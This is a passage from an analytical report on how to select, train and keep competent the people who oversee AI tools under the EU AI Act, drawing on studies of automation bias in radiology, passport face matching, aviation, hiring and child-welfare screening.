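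Eleven of the readers were inexperienced and eleven were moderately experienced. The other five had more than fifteen years' experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. All three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers got between five and six of the twelve mammograms right on average, and the inexperienced readers got between two and three.

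*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, published in 2025, found an even steeper gradient. Nine readers checked each brain scan for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel), once without AI and once with it. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table gives the results of both studies, and each percentage for the brain scans is based on 30 readings.

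| Task and measure | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly: AI suggestion right, then wrong | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 81.3%, then 24.8% | 82.3%, then 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable: without AI, then with a false AI finding | 63.3%, then 23.3% | 60.0%, then 46.7% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |

The false findings did not visibly change the overall share of scans that the very experienced readers rated unremarkable. This gives some support for using experienced overseers, but a handful of readers is weak evidence on which to base a law. The mammogram study doesn't show how its readers would have rated the twelve difficult mammograms without a suggestion, because they saw one every time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, praises the study's internal validity but warns against applying its figures to practice, partly because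 the AI system was simulated.

A third study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), compared medical students with primary care doctors as they diagnosed ear infections with advice from an invented AI tool. The researchers calculated an index of automation bias, on which a value above 1 means that the tool pulls people towards the wrong diagnosis. It was 1.4 for students, 1.2 for doctors with up to five years' experience, 1.1 for those with six to ten years and 0.9 for those with eleven or more. The index fell by 0.2 between the students and the newest doctors, and by another 0.3 between the newest and the most experienced doctors. If the degree itself made the difference, most of the fall should have come between the students and the newest doctors.

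Passport officers are the main counterexample. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested staff of the Australian Passport Office on a task from their daily work. Software compares an applicant's photo with more than a million others and returns the eight closest matches. The officer then decides whether any of the eight shows the applicant, which would suggest a second passport under another name. The researchers gave each participant 180 of these lists, with 18 seconds for each, and placed an earlier photo of the applicant in half of them.

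Twenty-four review staff, who had worked at the office for 8.2 years on average, gave the right answer for 48.1% of the lists. Forty-eight untrained students and members of the public scored 47.6%. Answering "no match" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. Seven specialist examiners, who had much more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, scored 69.1%. But years of employment were not significantly related to accuracy among either the review staff or the examiners.

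The examiners' advantage was also limited to picking the wrong face less often. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as everyone else to report no match. Appointing them would therefore do a lot for an employer mainly worried about false accusations, but less than the overall score suggests for one mainly worried about clearing fraudulent applications.

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had reported a similar result the year before. Passport officers compared photos with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos and did no better than students on a second task. Some officers were very accurate, but length of experience did not explain which ones. Both studies are old, and face recognition software has changed since, but they tested the officers' own ability, which newer software doesn't automatically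 improve.

One possible reason that experience helps radiologists but not passport officers is feedback. An officer who lets a fraudulent application through may never hear about it, so she can repeat the same mistake for twenty years. White and colleagues cite research in which people matched faces more accurately after learning which of their answers were right. If this explanation is right, the recruiter has the same problem as the officer. She finds out how the people she hired turned out, but not how good the rejected applicants would have been, and those are the cases where a bad ranking does harm.

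### Experts who reject good advice

Overseers can also do harm by overriding correct outputs, and experience may make this more likely. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tend to rely too little on AI advice and novices too much. Experienced radiologists, for instance, were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis.

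*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) measures how often people accept wrong AI advice and how often they reject correct advice. Misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts in an art task, and from 51% to 44% in a professional dermatology task. Participants in the dermatology task who started with the right answer kept it despite wrong advice 85% of the time on average, compared with 67% in the art task. But those who started with a wrong answer accepted correct advice only 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art task. The two tasks differ in more than the participants' expertise, so the contrast is only suggestive.

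*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern in tutoring decisions. Experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions, while novices recruited online followed wrong ones more often. The novices were still more accurate overall. If a tool is usually right, someone who follows it blindly can be more accurate on average than an expert while catching none of its errors. An employer that judges overseers by overall accuracy could therefore appoint the wrong person.

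The ear-infection study is an exception. Its doctors with eleven or more years' experience were the least likely to be misled by the tool, and also the least likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the tool was right.

### Who gains from working with AI

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied the combined effect of good and bad advice. 140 radiologists examined chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, some with AI predictions and some without. For each of 15 possible findings, the radiologists estimated a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the true value. The researchers did not add errors to the AI predictions, because the model already made enough.

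Among the half of the radiologists who gained most from AI, the average error fell by 0.47 points, while among the other half it rose by 0.36. Yu and colleagues tried to predict who would gain from three facts that an employer could find on a CV: more than six years' experience, a specialism in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools. The group they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the other group by 0.09, which is practically the same. Previous use of AI tools did not identify the radiologists who would use this one well, which matters for the AI Act because Recital 91 links overseers' competence to AI literacy.

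This result is compatible with the mammogram study because Yu and colleagues measured the gain over all the AI's predictions, most of which were close to the truth. A radiologist who catches more errors but also rejects more good advice could show the same net gain as a colleague who does neither. Bad predictions still clearly made the radiologists less accurate. When the AI was off by less than 20 points, their error fell by about 0.7 points on average, but when it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by nearly 17. The second figure is based on only 371 judgements, and the first on more than 176,000.

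Newer results with language models suggest the opposite about who benefits. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), physicians chose treatments for stroke patients with and without AI support. With support, non-specialists improved from 60% to 85% correct and junior specialists from 67% to 83%, while expert specialists, who had less room to improve, showed no significant gain. An employer could use these results to judge who benefits from good advice, but not who would catch bad advice.

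Small studies can also miss real differences. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) found no significant difference in benefit between intermediate and senior doctors, but it had only 42 participants and warns against taking this as proof of equal benefit. Likewise, the passport study had only seven examiners, so their years of service may matter in ways it couldn't detect.

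### Measured skill

Skill at the task itself was a much better predictor. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who made smaller errors without AI also made smaller errors with it, both across all 15 findings combined and for most of them separately. Unaided skill did not predict who would gain from AI, but a hospital choosing an overseer cares more about how accurate that person will be when using it. The researchers recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to the particular tool, on cases that resemble the hospital's own patients, before deciding who should use it.

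The passport staff's scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so an employer could tell very little about someone's accuracy from knowing that she was a trained passport officer. White and colleagues suggest selecting staff by testing them on a simulation of the work, which they expect to bring substantial gains at little cost.

Asking people how good they are is a poor way to predict who will catch the machine's errors. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He and colleagues gave 249 online workers multiple-choice logic problems. The workers answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. In each set of six problems, the AI was right on four and wrong on two. Afterwards the workers estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their score averaged 45% correct, those who judged it accurately 61%, and those who underestimated it 72%. The overconfident workers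 switched to the AI's answer in only 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who judged their score accurately. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the overconfident workers kept theirs only 27% of the time.

Part of that gap may be luck. Yu and colleagues point out that a radiologist who happens to do badly on some X-rays without AI will probably do better on the same X-rays with AI, whether or not it helped her. They avoided this problem by measuring skill and gain on different patients. He and colleagues sorted their workers by the same six answers that they then compared, so anyone who had an unlucky round was more likely to count as overconfident. Among workers who took a short tutorial and then did another six problems, the underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, while the overestimators' rose from 46% to 51%. The tutorial may have contributed,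 but chance would produce the same convergence. Even so, none of these figures is a reason for an employer to accept an overseer's own word for her competence.

A test also has to cover the right skill. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked a language model panel's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something. A test containing only false positives would therefore have overstated their ability to catch errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that radiology residents sometimes categorized a case correctly despite a wrong AI estimate but still followed the AI when choosing what to do for the patient.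 This happened in 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly despite a wrong estimate, and a test of categorization alone would have missed it.

### Why a licence could matter more, or less, than these studies suggest

Comparing licensed radiologists with one another can't show what the licence is worth, because the people who would have failed to qualify are missing from the study. Even if medical training brought every doctor from almost no ability to a decent level, the remaining differences among doctors might be small and unrelated to any certificate, so finding no such relationship wouldn't show that the training was worthless. White and colleagues did include outsiders, and the review staff in their study did no better than the outsiders. But those staff had only limited training and no licence comparable to a doctor's, so the result is weak evidence about professions that are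 hard to enter.

Selection and training are also hard to separate. The passport office had no formal procedure for choosing its specialist examiners, but people who were good at matching faces may have been keener to stay in the role. The examiners' training, feedback or discussions with colleagues could equally explain their scores. The distinction matters less to a legislator, because a diploma that only filters out weak candidates still gives employers better overseers. It matters a great deal to the recruiter's employer, because if the examiners were good from the start, the employer should test several recruiters and pick the best rather than pay for a course that would achieve little.

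The experiments also contain far more errors than a usable product would. The AI was wrong on 30% of the mammograms in the main set and a quarter of the X-rays in the 2021 experiment, and half of the passport lists contained a match. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent one about every seven working days. In laboratory studies, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so real overseers may do worse than the participants did. On the other hand, a doctor completing a web survey has no patient to worry about and may take less care than she would at work.

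When errors are rare, total accuracy can also hide the value of experience. Suppose a mammography tool is wrong on 20 of 1,000 scans and the rates in the 2023 study hold. A very experienced radiologist would rate about nine of those 20 correctly, and an inexperienced one about four. The difference matters to five patients, but it adds only half a percentage point to accuracy over all 1,000 scans, so a hospital that looked at total accuracy might not notice it.

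### What each side can claim

Supporters of qualifications can fairly say that domain expertise helps. Radiologists caught more wrong suggestions than other physicians, and in the 2023 and 2025 studies wrong suggestions swayed experienced doctors less than beginners. This evidence does not justify letting people without medical training oversee diagnostic tools. But it favours training in the specific work, such as reading X-rays, over a broad degree, and it does not support a requirement as broad as Germany's engineering degree for supervisors of driverless vehicles.

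Supporters of the task-based view can fairly say that a formal qualification is too little to judge an overseer by. The radiologists misjudged half of the misleading X-rays, and the passport officers' scores ranged from very poor to very good. Where researchers measured skill directly, it predicted performance with AI better than anything on a CV did. But supporters haven't shown that qualifications are useless, because almost nobody has compared qualified overseers with capable people who lack the qualification.

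None of these studies tested recruiters. Judging an applicant differs from reading a scan because there is often no agreed right answer to check against, and experts may disagree about who deserved an interview. The recruiter's employer therefore can't assume to know whether her degree or her fifteen years of experience will help her catch a bad ranking. The employer could test this in an afternoon with forty CVs and a few planted errors.

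## Whether training creates competence and how long it lasts

Supporters of both approaches rely on training to fill the gaps in their rules. Germany's engineers must complete the manufacturer's course before they may supervise a driverless vehicle, and an employer that appoints overseers by task will probably send anyone who fails its test on a course. But courses differ in what they teach. The recruiter's employer could warn her that people tend to trust a ranking too much. It could explain how the tool reads CVs and where it goes wrong. Or it could have her spend an afternoon checking rankings, some of them faulty, and let her miss a few. All three could be called "oversight training", but experiments suggest that their effects differ.

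### Telling people about automation bias

The AI Act's remedy for automation bias is to make overseers aware of it, and an old aviation experiment tested something similar. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, asked whether the bias weakens when more than one person is watching. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 144 students operated a simple flight simulator, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed buttons at certain points on a map, while an automated aid prompted them to respond. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka had told all the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have avoided every error by checking them.

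The students received one of three briefings. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others were told that they had to. A third group was also told that people rely too much on such aids, what errors this causes and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

The briefing on automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed. Those who heard it followed an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for students told they could check the instructions and 3.31 for those told they must. Participants also overlooked an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid missed, and none of the briefings measurably changed that number. The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member had no measurable effect on either type of error.

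Another study in the same report suggests why the order to check did so little. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed a fault in the other. When they knew how reliable each source was, they generally followed the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. People may therefore follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't look at the other evidence, rather than because they dismiss it. If so, the recruiter may judge a CV sensibly once she opens it, so her training has to get her to open it.

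The result for pairs is only loosely relevant to the Act's two-person rule for biometric identification. The Act requires two people to verify a match separately, which Skitka did not test. In the study, the second student had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments, and the pilot pressed all the buttons.

The participants were also students who used the simulator shortly after their briefing, so the experiment can't show whether a warning still works a month later. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Briefed students followed about a third fewer wrong instructions, but they still followed more than 40%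 of the wrong instructions they were given.

### Letting people experience the failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with the help of a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced the system failing to raise an alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

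People who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarm afterwards and overlooked fewer faults that the system had not flagged. They had learned that the alarm might stay silent, but they were no better at checking the system's diagnoses and followed wrong ones no less often.

Skitka's briefing produced the opposite pattern. It reduced how often people followed wrong instructions but not how many events they overlooked. Together, the results suggest that people may not transfer what they learn about one type of failure to another. They don't establish that a talk prevents one error and practice the other, because the tasks differed and 24 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. To cover both types of failure, the recruiter's practice cases should include applicants whom the tool ranked wrongly and missing licences that it failed to flag.

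Failures can be memorable enough to be worth including in training. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether this was their first or second failure. Bad experiences with the aid had the stronger effects. Teachers have also begun to combine explanation with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot in a web application built for the exercise.

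### Courses that teach the work itself

An employer can also train overseers in the underlying work, hoping they will then recognise wrong outputs. Passport offices, border agencies and police forces do this for staff who compare photos of faces. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven such courses and tested four. Before and after the course, participants decided whether pairs of photos showed the same person, and the researchers compared their progress with that of people who took an unrelated or ineffective course.

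| Course | People who took it | Change in accuracy compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Half-day course in person | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Three-day course in person | 32 officers and civilian staff of a UK police service | Improvement on a standard face-matching test and on one that included upside-down faces; none on a test based on police casework |

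The results for the half-day course were 5 to 14 times more likely if it had no effect on accuracy than if it improved accuracy. Yet 93% of its trainees believed they had improved, compared with 31% of the control group, who had taken a course in resolving conflicts. The recruiter's employer would therefore learn very little from a feedback form at the end of her course.

The three-day course taught the slow, feature-by-feature comparison that forensic examiners use. After it, the police staff got 72% of the casework pairs right, about the same as the student control group's 71%. Towler and colleagues suggest that the casework photos may have been too poor to show the details that the course taught people to compare. If so, the course may be of little use to police who have to work with such photos.

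Many organisations treat attending a face identification course as evidence of competence, and courts have accepted training as evidence of expertise. The four courses Towler and colleagues tested qualified people to make identification decisions in their own organisations. Only two of the eleven courses mentioned research on how often people misidentify faces, and fewer than half warned that the task is difficult.

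Towler and colleagues tested people soon after each course, so they did not measure how long any benefit lasts, and they did not test longer training or apprenticeships. Forensic examiners, who do outperform novices, receive mentoring and feedback from senior colleagues over a long period. Every course in the review included exercises with feedback, so a few hours of feedback may not be enough. Because the photo tests included no suggestions from software, they measured skill in the work rather than resistance to a machine's errors. Still, an employer that hopes a short course will make its recruiter better at judging CVs should test her before and after, on two equally difficult sets of CVs.

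### Doctors who had taken a course in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the chatbot trial by Qazi and colleagues, which recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Their 20-hour course had covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases. For half of the doctors, three of the chatbot's six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

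Doctors offered only correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some wrong ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the averages include doctors who never read a wrong recommendation.

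The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points, or the same 14. The trial also had no group working without a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from correct advice raising the comparison group's scores rather than from errors harming the other doctors' performance. Still, the result should worry an employer that plans to rely on a half-day course.

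*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1, tested a change to the display instead of more training. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors each worked on six cases, and three of the chatbot's recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. They also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

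The traffic light showed the doctors where to use their competence without changing it. This may work well for a hospital, but if the other models share the chatbot's mistake, the light will probably be green, and a doctor who has learned to check only the red cases will miss the mistake. The trial does not show how the doctors would perform after the light was removed, so a hospital shouldn't count their higher scores as proof of skill.

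People may also find it harder to resist trusting a language model than a gauge or an alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the output deserves, though the review found no study that had tested this directly. Until one does, results from flight simulators are only a rough guide to what a briefing would achieve for people using a chatbot.

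### What a duty to enable awareness can demand

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a software company could meet with a paragraph in the manual.

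In their view, that would not be enough. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so a provider has to find out whether its measures make overseers more aware, and that awareness is meant to reduce the bias. A provider could reply that the Act requires it only to "enable" awareness, and that it can't control what the recruiter remembers when busy. The wording partly supports that reply, and the courts have not yet settled the question.

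Skitka's experiment gives the provider a little support, because her briefing made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, the only error in the Act's narrow definition of automation bias. However, they still missed just as many of the problems that the machine failed to flag. A software company could therefore comply with point (b) and leave the recruiter just as likely to overlook an applicant's missing licence when the software doesn't flag it.

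The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer determines the recruiter's workload, her training and whether she has to answer for her decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that "necessary competence, training" in Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14, a reading they call plausible rather than certain. Employers would then also have to enable awareness, as far as they control the causes.

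Proving a breach would be difficult. Courts establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases, but one bad shortlist rarely proves automation bias, because the recruiter might have made the same choice without the tool. Psychologists usually detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and recreating those conditions for a lawsuit would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore see expert testimony as the only workable method for now. An expert could examine what the recruiter had been told about the bias and check the time stamps in the tool's logs for signs that she wasn't paying attention. An authority can realistically demand a warning about the bias, a suitable interface and usable records, but it can't inspect the recruiter's awareness directly.

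Sometimes nobody can establish that the outcome was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job and the employer interviews four of the men and three of the women. The provider's fairness threshold requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's, and the result fails because the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. But interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the overseer may reasonably decide that the process was fair. EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's threshold. If the provider, the employer and a court can each define the right outcome differently, it is hard to prove that the tool led her to the wrong one.

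The duty could even lead to too many overrides. A provider that fears a fine for automation bias has a reason to design prompts that encourage people to reject outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may tolerate this, because it doesn't mention the opposite bias, against machines, and seems to put human autonomy first. However, if a recruiter had learned to distrust every ranking, an applicant whom the tool had ranked correctly would lose an interview. Training therefore needs to include correct outputs among the faulty ones.

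They propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that companies have to keep their measures up to date. A standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement by experiment might be best, but they doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. The draft European standard has clauses on awareness and testing, which may be a step in this direction.

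### How skill fades

Even if the training works and the recruiter passes every test in January, her skill may decline once the tool reads most of the CVs for her. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people stay competent to oversee a system through practice, but the system takes over the work they used to practise on. It adds that a better system makes this worse, because people hand over more of the work and use their own judgement less often. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out.

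Gaube and colleagues point to decades of research on similar questions in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, including Bainbridge's 1983 work. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion that gave a related warning that people who work alongside AI systems miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. The recitals of the final Act do not repeat this warning.

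The recruiter may get worse at spotting good applicants because she reads fewer CVs. Daily use might make her better at recognising the tool's typical faults, unless faults are so rare that she hardly ever sees one. If the tool breaks down, she has to rank 300 applicants by hand. Gaube and colleagues call this "handover" and treat it as the least demanding form of effective oversight, but even this requires her to be able to do the work alone. A recruiter hired after the tool arrived may never have learned to do it, in which case a refresher course won't be enough.

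The World Economic Forum article supports its argument with examples and the rising test scores of AI systems, but it includes no measurements of people's skill before and after they started using AI. The mechanism it proposes for skill loss is plausible, though the examples don't show how quickly or how much skill declines.

The loss of skill is hard to measure. A hospital could compare how many tumours its radiologists found without AI in the months before a tool arrived with how many they find without it a year later. A fall would be a warning sign, but the patients might have changed, especially if the hospital now sends certain types of scan to the tool, or the radiologists might have been busier. Records from similar hospitals that never bought the tool would help to separate these explanations, and randomly deciding which radiologists get the tool first would help more. If the radiologists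 did get worse, they might have lost the ability to see small tumours or got used to looking less carefully. Practice would address lost ability, while careless looking may need only a change of habit.

Some losses of unaided skill also don't matter much. If the recruiter can no longer rank 300 CVs in two days but still judges forty accurately, she can do most of the oversight tasks in the worked example. With a list of tasks, the employer can identify which unaided skills it has to preserve.

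### Practice without the system, and renewal

A diploma shows what someone could do when she graduated. A one-time employer test also becomes outdated, and after three years and several software updates it may not be much better evidence of competence than the diploma. Both approaches therefore need to add regular practice without the system and an expiry date for proof of competence.

*The oversight paradox* compares this practice to the rule that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, and recommends that organisations require it instead of relying on individuals' good intentions. The recruiter's employer could have her rank the applicants for every tenth vacancy by hand. If ranking 300 applicants takes fifteen hours, that averages an hour and a half per vacancy across all ten. In the worked example, the forty CVs she judges with the ranks hidden serve as both practice and a check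 on the tool.

Practice may achieve little if an overseer never learns whether she was right, as the passport officers' long experience suggests. There is often no agreed answer when judging CVs, so a colleague could judge some of the same applicants separately and then discuss the differences with her. Towler and colleagues cite research in which people who were weak at comparing faces did better on later tests after working with someone good at it. An employer could therefore pair a new overseer with its best one rather than with whoever is free.

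Hospitals have to be more careful, because switching off a good tool so that staff can practise could harm a patient. A radiologist can instead read each scan before she sees the AI's marks, or practise on old scans with known diagnoses, which also give her immediate feedback.

How often an overseer should have to prove her competence again is largely guesswork. Skitka and Towler and colleagues measured the effect of training almost immediately afterwards, so their results can't be used to set an interval. The intervals for air traffic controllers and for the German vehicle supervisor's helpers were set for work that differs from checking CVs. An employer could start with a short interval and extend it if the skill lasts. For example, the recruiter might repeat her test after three months and again after six, then move to a yearly test if she still finds nine of ten suitable applicants. She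 should also repeat it after a major update to the tool, even if her next test isn't due.

Renewal also has to depend on performance. If the recruiter only has to repeat the course, she will probably feel more competent afterwards, as nearly all of the face-comparison trainees did, but her employer will have learned nothing new about her ability. If she has to pass a test and fails, the employer has to give her time to practise and find another overseer in the meantime. A small firm with only one recruiter may have to stop using the tool until she passes.

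## Whether competent overseers can act, and the case that neither approach is enough

Suppose the recruiter passes every test and finds nine of every ten suitable applicants whose CVs were ranked low. Now suppose her manager doubles the number of vacancies she has to fill, ties her bonus to how fast she fills them and asks her to justify herself every time she departs from the ranking. She will probably catch far fewer errors, although she is as competent as before. Sceptics conclude that neither a list of competences nor a diploma makes oversight work. Some also argue that rules requiring oversight do harm, because they make bad systems look safe.

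### The argument that oversight rules protect bad systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes both arguments. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on the oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches. Twenty texts restrict fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that a person keeps discretion, for instance by reminding judges that they need not follow a risk score. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means that the person can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers other information.

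Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion helps only if people use it well, and he cites evidence that US judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk tool recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Understanding the algorithm doesn't reliably help either, because in some studies explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

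Bainbridge observed in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the machine. Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

This is true of some tasks but not others. The recruiter can easily tell that the tool has lost half of someone's work history, because the CV is in front of her, but she can't check whether a rejected applicant would have done well in the job. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnostic tasks, where people can in principle know the truth, from forecasts, where any person or model will sometimes be wrong. Green's claim is most convincing for forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

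Green's argument about false security draws on *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, when sentencing them. The court relied on judges' discretion as a safeguard and required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany its scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and when a score does change one, the defendant depends on a safeguard that the evidence suggests is weak. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to use at all.

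Green's main point is that the presence of a judge made it easier to accept a tool the court itself distrusted. A defender of the court could reply that a score might properly change some sentences without having changed this one, but that doesn't answer his point. Green adds that some systems would be unacceptable even with perfect overseers. If police officers corrected every false match by a face recognition system, the surveillance would become more accurate and harder for critics to oppose.

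### Blame without control

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because a face recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

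Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the leaders and the companies more responsible. He cites Elish (2019) on the long-standing pattern of blaming the operator when a technical system fails, even though the decisions of more powerful institutions typically shaped the harm.

Both ways of defining overseers could make this worse. A licence gives the employer a named professional to blame, and so does a table that assigns each task to one owner. In the worked example, if the recruiter's employer never gives her the hour she needs for the extra CVs, the table will mainly help the employer prove that a missed applicant was her fault.

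### Professionals who were free to ignore a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people who make hiring and lending decisions would correct a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe the experiment, which had three stages:

1. In Italy and Germany, 528 people acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decided how much of a loan to repay.
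2. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not.
3. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in twelve pairs. Some had advice from a fair AI, some from a generic AI and some from neither. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

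The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who used it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed its advice as readily as others followed the fair AI. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

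The generic AI influenced these people's choices even though they had full authority to choose either applicant. A rule requiring a university education would have admitted 94% of them, and 44% had more than five years' experience. They also knew about the risk of discrimination, which is roughly the kind of awareness Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires for automation bias.

They didn't always follow the AI, though. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always taking its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. Even people who often ignore a system's advice can make more discriminatory decisions because of it.

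The experiment is weaker evidence about people whose job is to look for unfairness. Nobody had assigned the professionals to detect discrimination, and their pay depended only on the applicants' performance. The thirteen who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops said that at work they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they may have lacked fitting intentions rather than knowledge or power.

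The Joint Research Centre's own summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system. The system would include clear guidelines on overriding the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data showing decision-makers their own performance and possible biases.

### Child-welfare staff who overrode wrong scores

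De-Arteaga and colleagues found much better oversight in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which cases to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarises hundreds of pieces of administrative data in a score from 1 to 20. The tool marked a case for mandatory investigation if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough. A worker then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

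Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes read zeros in place of real data, so it displayed the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done up to December 2017. After exclusions, their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

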